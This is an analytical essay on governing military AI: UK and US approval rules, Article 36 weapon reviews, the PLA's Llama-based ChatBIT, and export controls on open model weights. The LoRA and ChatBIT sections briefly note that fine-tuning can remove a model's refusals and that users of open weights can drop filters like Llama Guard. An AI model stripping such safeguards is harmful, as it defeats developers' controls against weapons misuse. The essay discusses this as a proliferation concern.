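The British Ministry of Defence published its rules, Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. JSP 936 is much broader than the American directive because it applies to AI across the ministry, including decision-support tools and language models that are not part of a weapon. It is meant to turn five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022 into duties for project teams. The principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability.

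Each main part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who answers for how that organisation applies the rules. In large bureaucracies, a committee often approves a system and no individual can later explain why, and the post is a way to address this. However, the officer's independence is limited because an army officer in this post, for example, works for the army and will hear from colleagues who need the equipment.

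Project teams assess a system's risks from the planning stage and reassess them throughout its life. Riskier projects need approval from more senior people, and the most serious cases go to the top of the ministry and to ministers. This resembles the American senior review, but it depends on the assessed risk instead of the type of weapon. The British approach can therefore require senior approval for dangerous software that falls outside the directive's definitions. It also gives teams a reason to rate the risk of their own projects one level lower.

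The team must then argue that the system is safe enough for its intended use. British engineers call this argument a safety case. It consists of claims about a particular system in a particular setting, each supported by evidence. For software that detects vehicles from a drone, the main claim might be that it will not cause operators to attack civilian vehicles more often than an agreed limit. The supporting claims would be that the test images resemble the area where the software will be used, that the classifier's error rate is below a stated figure, and that operators catch most of the remaining errors. A reviewer can challenge any of these. If operators had two minutes for each decision in the trial but will have ten seconds in the field, the claim about operators fails, and the main claim probably does too.

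A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. In the official review of 2009, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the fire hazard, largely because the people who prepared it assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. An AI team that has spent three years on a product is likely to make the same mistake unless an outsider tries to prove the team wrong.

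There is little public evidence of how the UK Ministry of Defence has applied JSP 936. It does not appear to publish the risk ratings or safety arguments for individual systems, or to report how many projects its officers have rejected. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for a "digital targeting web" linking sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027. The web would be a demanding first test of JSP 936, because much of its AI would recommend targets without being a weapon.

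### Why neither regime is certification

Certification has a fairly clear meaning in aviation. A regulator that did not build the aircraft checks it against published requirements, issues a certificate for the design, and can withdraw the certificate if a dangerous fault appears. Armed forces can work this way too. After the Nimrod review, Britain set up the Military Aviation Authority, which belongs to the Ministry of Defence but is separate from the people who buy and fly its aircraft.

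Directive 3000.09 has a weaker version of each element. The three officials who approve a weapon do not work for its programme manager, but they belong to the department that wants to use it. Their criteria are public, but terms such as "appropriate" and "sufficient" do not set measurable standards. The approval does not cover a weapon that has been substantially changed, but the directive has no procedure for withdrawing approval from an unchanged weapon that turns out to be dangerous. The defence secretary could order troops to stop using it, but that would be a command decision by the weapon's owner rather than a withdrawal of approval.

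JSP 936 does not provide independent certification against a fixed standard either. Its named officers and senior approvers are insiders, and a safety case is an argument about one system. Parts of an AI weapon may still need certificates, for example for airworthiness or explosives safety. The American guidebook includes advice on supporting certifiers whose requirements were hard to reconcile with machine learning. A drone could therefore be certified as safe to fly without any comparable certificate for how it chooses targets.

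To fill this gap, NATO's defence ministers set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022. Its first task was to write a "user-friendly" certification standard for responsible AI by the end of 2023. Companies and armed forces across the alliance were to use the standard to check that new projects followed NATO's principles and international law. NATO does not appear to have published a finished standard by December 2026. According to *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI* (Callahan, 2025), NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 aims instead to ensure that systems follow a verifiable framework for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Shared tests would be useful, but each ally would still have to decide what result is good enough.

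The delay is understandable, because a single standard would have to cover both logistics software and loitering munitions, and 32 governments would have to agree on it. Starting with one narrow use, such as detecting vehicles from the air, and setting the test data, conditions and permitted error rate for that would probably have been easier.

### Speed and independence

The case for speed is strongest in a war where both sides adapt every few weeks. If a test takes six months and the enemy changes its jamming every two months, testers will approve a drone that no longer works. Soldiers may die while waiting for a better weapon, and those deaths do not appear in test reports. A slow process also encourages commanders to buy equipment outside it. The directive partly reflects this argument, since it requires weapons that engineers can reprogram quickly.

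Independent testing is valuable because the people who build and buy a weapon want it to pass. A programme manager's career depends on keeping to schedule, and the company needs the revenue from the sale. Callahan, who works for the AI company Scale AI, argues that armies should test models against thousands of ambiguous cases, such as a convoy of the kind of pickup truck that both civilians and fighters drive. This is good advice, but Scale AI builds such evaluations and so has an interest in armies using them. An army that buys both its models and its tests from industry still needs its own people who can tell whether the tests were hard enough.

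Speed and testing conflict less than the Pentagon's cuts imply. Much of the delay in a traditional programme comes from testers who arrive late and find faults that are expensive to fix. The guidebook recommends involving testers throughout, which can save time but requires more of them. Halving the independent testing office while asking for faster approval makes the Pentagon more likely to gain speed by skipping tests.

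A faster process could also grant narrower approvals. An army might field a vehicle detector in open country after a few weeks, with a person confirming each target, and wait for more evidence before allowing it in cities. The approval could expire after 90 days unless independent testers had seen data from the field and agreed to renew it. The same condition would suit the urgent waiver in Directive 3000.09, which currently has no time limit.

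## Legal review of AI weapons under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that has joined the protocol to review any new weapon, or new means or method of fighting, that it studies, develops, buys or adopts. The state must determine whether the protocol, or any other international law that applies to that state, would prohibit using the weapon or method "in some or all circumstances". The state may not field a weapon if its use would be prohibited in all circumstances, and the reviewer should attach conditions if it would be prohibited only in some. Other treaties ban the development of particular weapons, such as chemical ones, whereas Article 36 covers new weapons of every kind. Britain also cannot rewrite Article 36 the way its ministry can rewrite JSP 936, a national policy, or the way the Pentagon can waive its own senior reviews in an emergency.

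Article 36 is one of the few rules of IHL that apply in peacetime. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, reads the word "study" in Article 36 to include research that a state pays a company or university to do. A review at that stage can be brief, but should become more demanding once development starts. Article 36 does not bind companies, but a government must review any weapon it buys from them. Buchan thinks a government must also review a weapon that it examines for an export licence.

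### Who is bound and who conducts reviews

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but researchers know of fewer than 20 that review new weapons. Others may do so in secret, though Buchan thinks many probably do not comply. The protocol doesn't prescribe a method or require a standing committee, so a single official can carry out a review. The campaign group Article 36 (2016), named after the provision, notes that states need not show their reviews to anyone and that no international body checks compliance. A state can therefore ignore the duty for decades without much risk of exposure. But where a state takes the duty seriously, its lawyers can insist on a review that a programme manager would prefer to skip.

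States are slowly improving how they review weapons. In the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series*, Liivoja reports that Estonia and Finland have formalised their procedures and France has issued instructions to its reviewers. Australia has convened three expert meetings on reviewing autonomous weapons, most recently in Geneva in March 2025, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

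The United States and Israel are the only states outside the protocol that are known to conduct reviews. The United States conducts them as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Israel calls reviews the best way to ensure that it uses only lawful weapons, but has not accepted a legal duty to hold them. Buchan argues that both must review weapons anyway under Common Article 1, the duty to ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions. As Buchan reads it, this duty requires a review only before fielding and only for compliance with IHL. Article 36 requires the review to start earlier and to cover all the international law that binds the state, including human rights and environmental law.

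### Reviewing a loitering munition

Suppose an army wants to buy a loitering munition with a vision model that recognises armoured vehicles. The operator draws a search area on a map. The munition flies there and dives at the first vehicle the model scores above a set threshold.

In the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024), Colonel Damian Copeland of the Australian Defence Force sets out four steps of a traditional review. The reviewer first asks whether the item is a weapon, means or method of warfare, as this munition plainly is. The reviewer then looks for a specific ban. No treaty bans autonomous weapons as such, but if the munition scattered bomblets, the Convention on Cluster Munitions could prohibit it for states that have joined. Third, the reviewer applies the general bans on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or are indiscriminate by nature. An ordinary anti-tank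 warhead is unlikely to cause unnecessary suffering in the legal sense, and data on the munition's accuracy help to show whether it is indiscriminate. Finally, the state may add its own policy limits.

A conventional missile could pass at this point. Traditional reviews don't normally examine distinction, proportionality and precautions, because compliance depends on the person who fires the weapon. But this munition performs some of that person's tasks, so Copeland proposes an additional "functional review" to assess how well the software performs each targeting task where the army expects to use it. The Geneva expert group similarly agreed by consensus in 2023 that reviews should consider technical performance, intended use and types of targets.

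For the munition, the functional review might look like this:

| What the reviewer asks | Evidence that would answer it | Condition the approval could impose |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model mistake civilian vehicles for armoured ones? | Flights over both kinds in each terrain and season, with a count of wrong matches | Use only in open country by daylight |
| Does it attack armoured vehicles that the law protects? | Trials with armoured ambulances built on the same hull as troop carriers | No launch where such vehicles may be operating |
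| What happens if the crew surrenders? | Staged trials in which crews climb out with their hands up | An operator watches the video and can call off the dive |
| Can the operator always stop it? | Repeated attempts to abort, including under jamming | The munition breaks off if it loses the data link |
| Whom else would the blast hit? | Measured blast effects, and tests of whether the camera detects people nearby | A minimum distance from buildings, and a commander's estimate of civilian harm before launch |

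The reviewer can also use the test results to decide how large a search area to allow. Suppose that in trials over open country, the munition inspects 400 civilian vehicles and attacks none of them. If the trials are independent, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that it would wrongly attack fewer than 0.75 per cent of civilian vehicles there. In towns it attacks 12 out of 400, or 3 per cent. On a flight over a town, it might pass 40 civilian vehicles before it finds an armoured vehicle. The chance that it attacks at least one of the 40 is then 1 − 0.97⁴⁰, or about 70 per cent. In open country, where it might pass only two, the chance is at most about 1.5 per cent. The reviewer could sensibly forbid use in towns and limit the search area and flight time elsewhere, so that the munition rarely passes more than two civilian vehicles.

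Buchan gives a similar example of an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun, which distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed on firm ground in good weather, but much less well otherwise. The reviewer would give commanders a checklist of these conditions. Engineers can also build some limits into a weapon. A munition that will not fly outside its approved area is safer than one that relies on operators to follow the same restriction in a manual.

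### Turning a legal standard into a measurable one

The law does not specify whether a 1.5 per cent chance of attacking a civilian vehicle is acceptable, so the reviewer has to choose a limit and defend it, perhaps by comparing the weapon with a trained gunner or with the munition the army already uses.

Proportionality is harder still, because a target's value changes during a battle. A tank leading an assault on a town may justify a risk to bystanders that the same tank in a repair yard would not. Laboratory tests can't establish in advance what harm would be "excessive", so an engineer who writes a fixed limit on civilian deaths into the software will sometimes get the law wrong.

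It helps to separate the estimate of civilian harm from the judgement about whether that harm is excessive. Testers can measure how accurate the estimate is. For example, they might use a tool to predict how many people are in each of 200 buildings and compare the predictions with a count. If the true number is more than double the prediction in one building out of ten, the approval could require commanders to plan for a higher figure. The commander, who knows what the attack is meant to achieve, would still judge whether the harm is excessive. This works only if the commander judges each strike, or at least a search area small enough to judge as a whole.

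The reviewer also has to decide how much to trust good test results that nobody can explain. Buchan warns that a model's excellent record of telling soldiers from civilians may be due to "more luck than judgement". This is too pessimistic about conditions that the testers sampled well, where a long record without errors is real evidence. Outside those conditions, the reviewer needs to know what the model is responding to. If it has learned to identify tanks by their tracks in mud, it may attack a bulldozer.

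Liivoja argues that soldiers cannot take constant care to spare civilians without knowing what a system can and cannot do. Liivoja adds that a weapon that behaves unexpectedly and cannot be switched off could count as indiscriminate by nature, since nobody can limit its effects. In that case, the reviewer might have to reject the munition altogether if it lacked the abort function in the table.

### When an update requires a new review

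Article 36 covers "new" weapons, and software companies may change their products every month. Buchan thinks that an existing weapon becomes new when it undergoes a material change, and that states need not review it continuously. A state must review the software that defends its networks again if programmers alter it so that it can attack the enemy's, but need not review a drone again if engineers make it lighter to save fuel. Australia's guide, by contrast, extends the review of autonomous weapons across their whole life cycle. An internal rule of the Australian Department of Defence requires a legal review of any "materially modified" weapon before it enters service. Britain has said that any change in a system's use or capability leads to further review.

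These tests are poorly suited to retraining, which can change a weapon's errors without changing its function. Suppose the munition's maker adds 5,000 winter pictures to the training data. The munition still recognises armoured vehicles and finds more of them in snow, but it now also attacks snowploughs. The maker could honestly describe this update as an improvement to an existing function.

A better test would be whether the update could change a fact the approval relied on. The reviewer would list those facts, such as how often the munition attacks the wrong target in open country and how long it takes to abort. Testers would measure them again after each update, using some images the maker has never seen. If the results stayed within the approved limits, an official could record that and allow the update. If they did not, or if the army wanted to use the munition somewhere new, the lawyers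 would have to review it again. This would take less work than a full review every month, but the army would need its own test team and the power to block updates.

This procedure does not work for systems that learn in the field, because they change without an update that anyone could hold back. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) looks for guidance in the review of cyber weapons, which also evolve. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* argues that Australia's requirement to trace how inputs produce outputs will be difficult to apply to systems that learn in the field. This is a fair objection for electronic warfare, where equipment has to adapt quickly to new enemy signals. It is much less persuasive for munitions, because a jammer that misreads a signal is less likely to kill a civilian than a munition that misreads a vehicle.

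Buchan thinks a state must also review its weapons again when it takes on new legal obligations. If the Geneva talks produce a binding protocol, states that join it would have to re-examine autonomous weapons they had already approved.

### Software that may not count as a weapon

Suppose the army also buys software that studies drone video and recommends which areas to search for tanks. This software cannot fire anything, so it probably isn't a weapon. It may still be a "means" of warfare, which lawyers commonly define as non-weapon equipment that directly affects a force's offensive capability. Using that definition, Buchan concludes that states must review software that helps identify targets, even if people make the final decision. The duty doesn't cover software for navigation or mapping terrain.

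American reviews cover only weapons and weapon systems, so the same tool might go unreviewed in the United States. Much depends on whether it is what the Netherlands and Switzerland call an "integral element" of the weapon. They would include a targeting sensor that an army buys as part of a missile system. A headquarters program that serves many kinds of weapon is harder to classify this way.

It can be hard to tell when a general-purpose model needs a legal review. A ministry may buy a language model to draft letters, which calls for no review, and staff may later use it to rank targets. Buchan says that a state must review surveillance software developed for the police as soon as it decides on a military application. By the same reasoning, the language model would need a review once the ministry decided to use it in targeting. In practice, an analyst under pressure may start using it that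 way without anyone making that decision or telling a lawyer.

### Details that suppliers withhold

A state that buys a weapon must conduct its own review and cannot rely on the opinion of the seller or of another government. Britain reviews equipment even if another country's armed forces already use it. A buyer can review a rifle with the rifle and a test range, but the reviewer of an AI munition also wants to see the training data, the results of earlier tests and the record of changes, which the maker may regard as trade secrets. The maker may not have all of this information if it built its model on another developer's foundation model.

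The buyer can still test the munition from the outside, by flying it over many vehicles and counting its errors. Such tests can reveal a high error rate but are unlikely to reveal a flaw that appears only when a vehicle carries a particular marking. In Buchan's view, technical experts must convince the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may have to restrict the system to defence or to stable surroundings, demand direct human control throughout, or refuse approval.

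This gives suppliers a commercial reason to be open, because a munition with fewer restrictions is worth more. The incentive disappears if the army is desperate for the weapon and the reviewer expects to be overruled. Buyers therefore do better to write access into the contract before they depend on the supplier. Australia's internal rule allows for this by requiring contractors to consult the department's lawyers on new weapons if their contract says so.

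### Australia's case for starting early

Legal reviews usually come late in a purchase, when a lawyer who finds a fault can only reject the weapon or restrict its use. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argued that the traditional method is not sufficient for autonomous weapons and that reviewers must be more involved in study and development. Copeland later divided the review into three stages, in which lawyers first tell the designers what the law requires, then decide whether the finished weapon is lawful, and then monitor it in service. In March 2024, Copeland reported that Australia had revised its guide to include the functional review and would test it for 12 to 24 months.

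The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) tells staff to seek legal advice "at the earliest opportunity" when they study or develop AI for a weapon system. The policy covers research, frontier models and software that is not a weapon. It is meant to implement the political commitments in the Political Declaration and the first two REAIM texts.

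Australia has also published an example of early legal work. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes the development of Athena AI, a decision-support tool from a small Brisbane company of the same name. The tool looks for non-combatants, protected symbols, and signs of surrender or injury, and warns the operator not to attack if it finds any. The project began in 2018 with government funding, and the team made "improved ethical decision making" one of its core performance measures.

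A former military legal officer wrote scenarios in which soldiers had to make difficult decisions with little intelligence to go on. Academics, defence scientists and industry reviewed them, and the team used them to plan the software's interface and rules. Philosophers, lawyers and human factors specialists then worked out with the engineers how code could support IHL. This work produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months to account for the model's performance, changes in the law and advice from weapons reviewers. At every project milestone, the team also checks a table that lists each ethical risk with the person responsible, the action needed and the date.

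Roberson and colleagues report several results that would help a reviewer. The team can trace each neural network's training data, settings and performance on footage not used in training. Operators can see the model's confidence and the probability of blast damage. The discussions also changed later features of the product. The case shows that a small company can do this work during development, which helps answer the obvious objection about cost.

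The evidence that the method makes attacks safer is much weaker. Roberson and colleagues give no error rates and do not compare operators with and without the tool. Testing was still to come, including an independent evaluation by government scientists. Bornstein works for the company, and most of the other co-authors work for the research centre that supported the project. The tool also needs to be tested for the danger that operators will treat the absence of a warning as permission to attack. Operators who used to look carefully may look less carefully once they have the tool, even if it misses one surrendering soldier in ten.

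Early involvement can compromise the lawyers too. A lawyer who has spent three years helping to design a munition will find it hard to declare it unlawful. The obvious remedy is to have one lawyer advise the designers and another decide on approval, although small states may struggle to find two people with the necessary training.

### Are national reviews enough?

In the early Geneva talks, the states that spoke most about legal reviews generally opposed new binding rules on autonomous weapons. They thought existing law was adequate and saw reviews as the way to apply it. States that wanted a ban were sceptical of reviews, Liivoja recalls, because few countries conducted them, fewer published them, and each applied its own interpretation of the law. One army could therefore approve a munition that another had rejected.

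The ICRC supports reviews and published a guide to them in 2006, but does not think they are enough. *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, also from the ICRC, calls for a new protocol, which would give every reviewer the same limits to apply. This is a strong argument for a protocol, because the reviewer of the munition had to invent most of the thresholds.

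Liivoja argues that states don't have to choose between reviews and a treaty, since a treaty would have little effect unless states could check their weapons against it. This seems right, but how much reviewers could check would depend on the treaty's wording. During the 2026 talks, the United States proposed the phrase "good faith human judgement and care", and many delegations objected that it would not protect civilians well enough, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. A reviewer can test whether an operator is able to stop a munition in time, but not whether its future users will act in good faith.

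### Why a passed review does not make an attack lawful

A review covers the normal or expected use of a weapon, not its possible misuse. Buchan illustrates the difference with a soldier who fires into dense woodland. The attack is probably indiscriminate if she has only heard rustling, but probably not if she is crossing enemy territory and, according to intelligence reports, the enemy plans to attack from those trees. A review of her rifle would give the same result in both cases.

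The same is true of the munition. Suppose a commander launches it in daylight over open country, as the approval allows, after hearing that UN peacekeepers are driving armoured vehicles through the area to evacuate a village. The munition may work exactly as it did in the trials and still kill people the commander had a duty to protect. An enemy can also cause errors that the reviewer never saw, for example by disguising a school bus as a military transport.

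Conditions of use protect civilians only if the people using the weapon know them. Australia's policy requires the official responsible for a system to document its risks, limits and controls, and to pass on that documentation before handing over the system. Other armies may keep the review secret, even from the units that need it. A commander who knows the limits may still break them, particularly if no other weapon is available and enemy tanks have reached the edge of a town.

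## Chinese military use of Llama and the proliferation question

An army's conditions on a weapon bind only that army, and software can easily reach others. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) had built a military tool called ChatBIT on Llama, a language model from the American company Meta. They didn't have to steal the model because Meta publishes Llama's weights for anyone to download, although its licence at the time forbade military use.

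### What the researchers built

*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters report, identifies six researchers, some at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body, and others at two Beijing universities. They fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter version of Llama on 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could process intelligence and answer questions. They hoped to use later versions for strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions. They did not say whether any unit had used the tool, and China's defence ministry did not respond to Reuters.

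The Chinese researchers made modest claims for ChatBIT, but some coverage inflated them. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), a review of the Chinese papers for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, reports that ChatBIT outscored Vicuna-13B, another adaptation of Llama, which allegedly reached about 90 per cent of GPT-4's performance. Articles such as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open-source Llama model* then attributed the 90 per cent figure to ChatBIT.

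The comparison used BLEU and ROUGE, which mainly count how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "the brigade is north of the river", the answer "the brigade is south of the river" matches six of the seven words. These scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a commander could rely on the tool.

Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) used to train most models. The comparison is misleading because Meta had already done the expensive training, and fine-tuning needs far less data. Vicuna's developers fine-tuned their model on only about 70,000 conversations.

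Other Chinese groups were experimenting with Llama. Researchers at the aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to plan how a fighter should jam enemy radar, while a smaller learning agent made moment-to-moment adjustments. Cheung reports that this raised the agent's score in a simulation by 25 to 31 per cent, but AVIC's researchers had defined the score and the test involved no real radar. Researchers at the arms maker NORINCO explored using Llama 2 to control simulated forces in exercises.

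### Meta's answer and its change of policy

Meta told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". This was true but had no practical effect, and Cheung calls such licence terms "paper tigers". To enforce its terms, Meta would have to discover the breach and then find a court with jurisdiction over a Chinese military institute. In this case the researchers had published their work, but an army that kept quiet would probably never face a complaint.

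Tom's Hardware reported that Meta also dismissed the importance of an outdated version of its model. That is a fair point about ChatBIT's abilities, but anyone could download the newer versions just as easily.

Within days of the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024) named Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril among Meta's partners and said Scale AI was fine-tuning Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Fortune (2024) noted that the timing was awkward because ChatBIT did roughly what Meta was now allowing contractors to do.

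Meta later extended permission to Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand and, in September 2025, to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and EU institutions. Kaplan (2025), in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, explains that open weights suit armed forces because they can run the model on their own secure computers, fine-tune it on secret data and install it on equipment in the field, without sending anything to an AI company. A hostile army that downloads the model gains the same advantages. Meta's old ban had mainly restrained law-abiding users, whom Meta now allows to use the model.

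Chinese developers now have less need for American model weights. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey et al., 2025) reports that researchers at Xi'an Technological University used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations automatically. In the United States, Scale AI has demonstrated a product called Defense Llama for command and targeting. Most of the public evidence comes from academic papers and company announcements, which reveal much more about experiments than about what armies use.

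### Why weights spread unlike weapons

Model weights are a file, which can be copied at almost no cost without affecting the original. A country that gives away missiles has fewer left, and the recipient usually needs its spare parts and technicians. At two bytes per parameter, a 13-billion-parameter model takes up 26 gigabytes, and engineers can compress it to about 6.5, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Meta cannot delete the copies that other people have downloaded, even if it removes the model from its website.

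Adapting a model is cheap too. Cheung describes low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, as a crucial technique in Chinese work on Llama. A language model consists largely of matrices, which are grids of numbers. LoRA leaves a matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

*W′* = *W* + *BA*

In a 13-billion-parameter Llama, a typical *W* has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26.2 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, developers train only 81,920 numbers, about 0.3 per cent as many. They can use the same method to teach a model military vocabulary or to remove its refusals to discuss weapons.

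In *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI*, Acen (2025) sees promise in technical safeguards and usage restrictions for open models. Acen's examples are Llama Guard, a separate model that detects harmful outputs, and BLOOM, an open model released with restrictions on use. Neither would have stopped ChatBIT, because anyone who runs the weights can leave out the filter, and BLOOM's restrictions depend on a licence, as Llama's did. Acen also proposes an early-warning system for suspicious military uses, which might at least help governments notice them sooner.

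To turn model weights into a weapon, however, an army also needs sensors, current intelligence and munitions, and the largest open models run only on servers with several expensive chips. Mishra and colleagues warn that open models let terrorist groups and militias do more damage. The risk is greatest where a small model is enough and the remaining parts are easy to buy, as with a cheap attack drone.

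### The argument of "Mind the Gap"

Most proposals to limit the spread of AI concern models that might help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that this focus neglects the current military use of AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance.

In their account, companies train foundation models on personal information from websites and data brokers, and some of it remains in the finished model. An adversary can then use the model to identify, profile or track people, so commercial data can end up informing military target lists. The proliferation is covert because the product is an ordinary commercial model and nobody treats its spread as an arms transfer.

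Khlaaf and colleagues reject the two most popular controls. One is a threshold based on computing power. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. ChatBIT supports their objection. A standard estimate of training effort is six operations per parameter per token, and Cheung puts the base model's training data at one trillion tokens:

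6 × (13 × 10⁹) × 10¹² ≈ 8 × 10²²

The base model was therefore more than 1,000 times below the threshold.

The other control is to keep weights private. Khlaaf and colleagues call this futile because attackers can use a model's answers alone to extract its training data or train an imitation of it. They want developers to remove personal data from training sets, and governments to extend export limits on such data to cover models trained on it. They also want every military system to have a traceable supply chain, and they want armies to assess whether they can build foundation models without relying on commercial ones.

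The claim about personal data is the weakest part of the argument. One trillion tokens of text take up roughly four terabytes, about 150 times as much as the weights of the model trained on them. A model mostly retains what appears often in its training data, so it may reproduce a minister's biography but probably not details about a farmer whose name appeared on one web page. The information it retains is also months or years old. An army needs phone records, drone video or informants to find where a person is now. The main precedents in the paper, Israeli targeting systems used in Gaza, were not foundation models, as Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge.

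A stronger version of their argument would focus on a language model's general ability to read. Suppose an army has intercepted 200,000 messages in a language that few of its analysts know. At one minute per message, one analyst would need about 3,300 hours, or two years of full-time work, to read them. A language model could translate the messages, summarise them and link the names in them within days, even if its training data contained no personal data. Removing personal data would protect privacy but not eliminate this ability. ChatBIT, which its developers built to process intelligence, fits this version better than the original argument.

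The word "futile" is also too strong. One of the attacks that Khlaaf and colleagues cite recovered only one layer of a commercial model's weights. Imitating a model from its answers takes many queries, and a company can detect and block them or close the customer's account. It can't do this once it has published the weights, so keeping them private does slow the spread.

Their claim that such capabilities spread unnoticed is better supported. The ChatBIT paper had been public for months before Reuters reported it, and export officials had no forms to check.

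### China's draft export controls and the American rules

China, whose open models are now popular abroad, faces the same problem as an exporter. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The two most relevant military provisions, described in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), would ban the export of core technology for large models trained on sensitive national data and for agents that serve national defence. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) also reports a proposed ban on exporting technology that generates malicious code, and proposed restrictions on tools that discover software vulnerabilities.

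The draft covers installing a restricted model on servers abroad, but not access through a website, an app or a programming interface. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that most AI technologies would remain freely exportable and that open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The consultation closed on 15 November, and exporters must register certain transfers until the final rules take effect.

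Beijing gives up little by banning exports of defence agents, because few governments would sell such systems anyway. The ban protects Chinese secrets at least as much as it limits proliferation. The exemption for public technology is realistic, but it makes the decision to release a model critical, because the exemption applies from then on. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 while the consultation was open. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered to release models openly and license them overseas. Registration lets officials know which models are leaving the country, but it is a much weaker check than a licence they can refuse.

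The United States has no equivalent rule for open weights, and its export controls generally exclude published software. In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of the most advanced closed models. Caixin's *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) explains that officials believed exporting to any foreign country, even an ally, would make China more likely to obtain the technology. The Trump administration rescinded these restrictions in May 2025.

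In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models, then withdrew the order within three weeks, according to RANE (2026), a risk consultancy. These were closed models that customers reached through Anthropic's service, so the order could cut off foreign users immediately. China's draft does not restrict this kind of access, so a foreign army could keep using a restricted model if it was willing to send its questions to a Chinese company.

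### What to decide before the work starts

Developers can also set limits of their own. Suppose a company plans to fine-tune an open vision model so that a drone can find artillery. Before it commits money, it could work through these decisions:

| Decision | Question | A limit the company could choose |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing weights | What could a rival do with our version that it cannot already do with public models? | Publish nothing beyond the original base model |
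| Publishing papers | Would the paper help others test such systems, or mainly help them build one? | Publish the test methods and withhold the labelled images and training recipe |
| Export terms | Does the buyer need the weights, or only the results? | Host the model, or forbid resale and require the buyer to account for every copy |
| Capture | What would an enemy learn from a drone that lands intact? | Carry only a small model for this task, encrypted, with a key that the drone erases when it loses power |
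| Retraining | Could the buyer turn an artillery detector into a detector of people? | Build hardware that runs only models the company has signed |

The first row covers how much difference a release makes. If public models already find artillery nearly as well as the company's model, withholding it achieves little. But if the company has trained on rare recordings of enemy equipment, its model may be the only good one. With LoRA, the company can keep its additions in a separate file and never publish them, even though the base model is public.

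Capture matters more as armies put models on weapons. Cheung found that PLA experts want lightweight models for front-line equipment with little computing power, and Kaplan promotes Llama for use on devices in the field. An enemy who recovers the drone's model can test it on thousands of pictures of disguised guns until one fools it. The company could keep the model at headquarters and send it video over a radio link, but then jamming would disable the drone. Many armies will accept the risk of capture to get a drone that works under jamming, and they should then assume that the enemy will eventually have the model.

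Limits on retraining involve a similar compromise. If only the company can change the model, a buyer at war may wait weeks for an update after the enemy repaints its artillery. The company could instead let the buyer add new pictures of artillery but require a fresh test and approval for any new class of target. Neither this limit nor a signature check will stop a capable state that controls the hardware and has time to modify it, but both work better against a casual buyer or a militia that captures a few drones.

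All these limits make the product less attractive. Armies like open weights because no foreign company can watch, change or switch off the model. A supplier that keeps control of its model can't offer that. A government that wants suppliers to choose the safer option will probably have to require it of all of them, through export licences or its own contracts.

### The case for openness

Open models also make one part of a development code easier to follow, because an army that runs an open-weight model on its own computers knows that it is using the version it tested. It cannot assume this of a model that a supplier updates through the cloud. Clegg adds that open-source systems have helped people find security vulnerabilities. But published weights do not reveal the training data or show how a model will behave, so "Mind the Gap"'s demand for a traceable supply chain applies to open-weight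 models as much as to closed ones.

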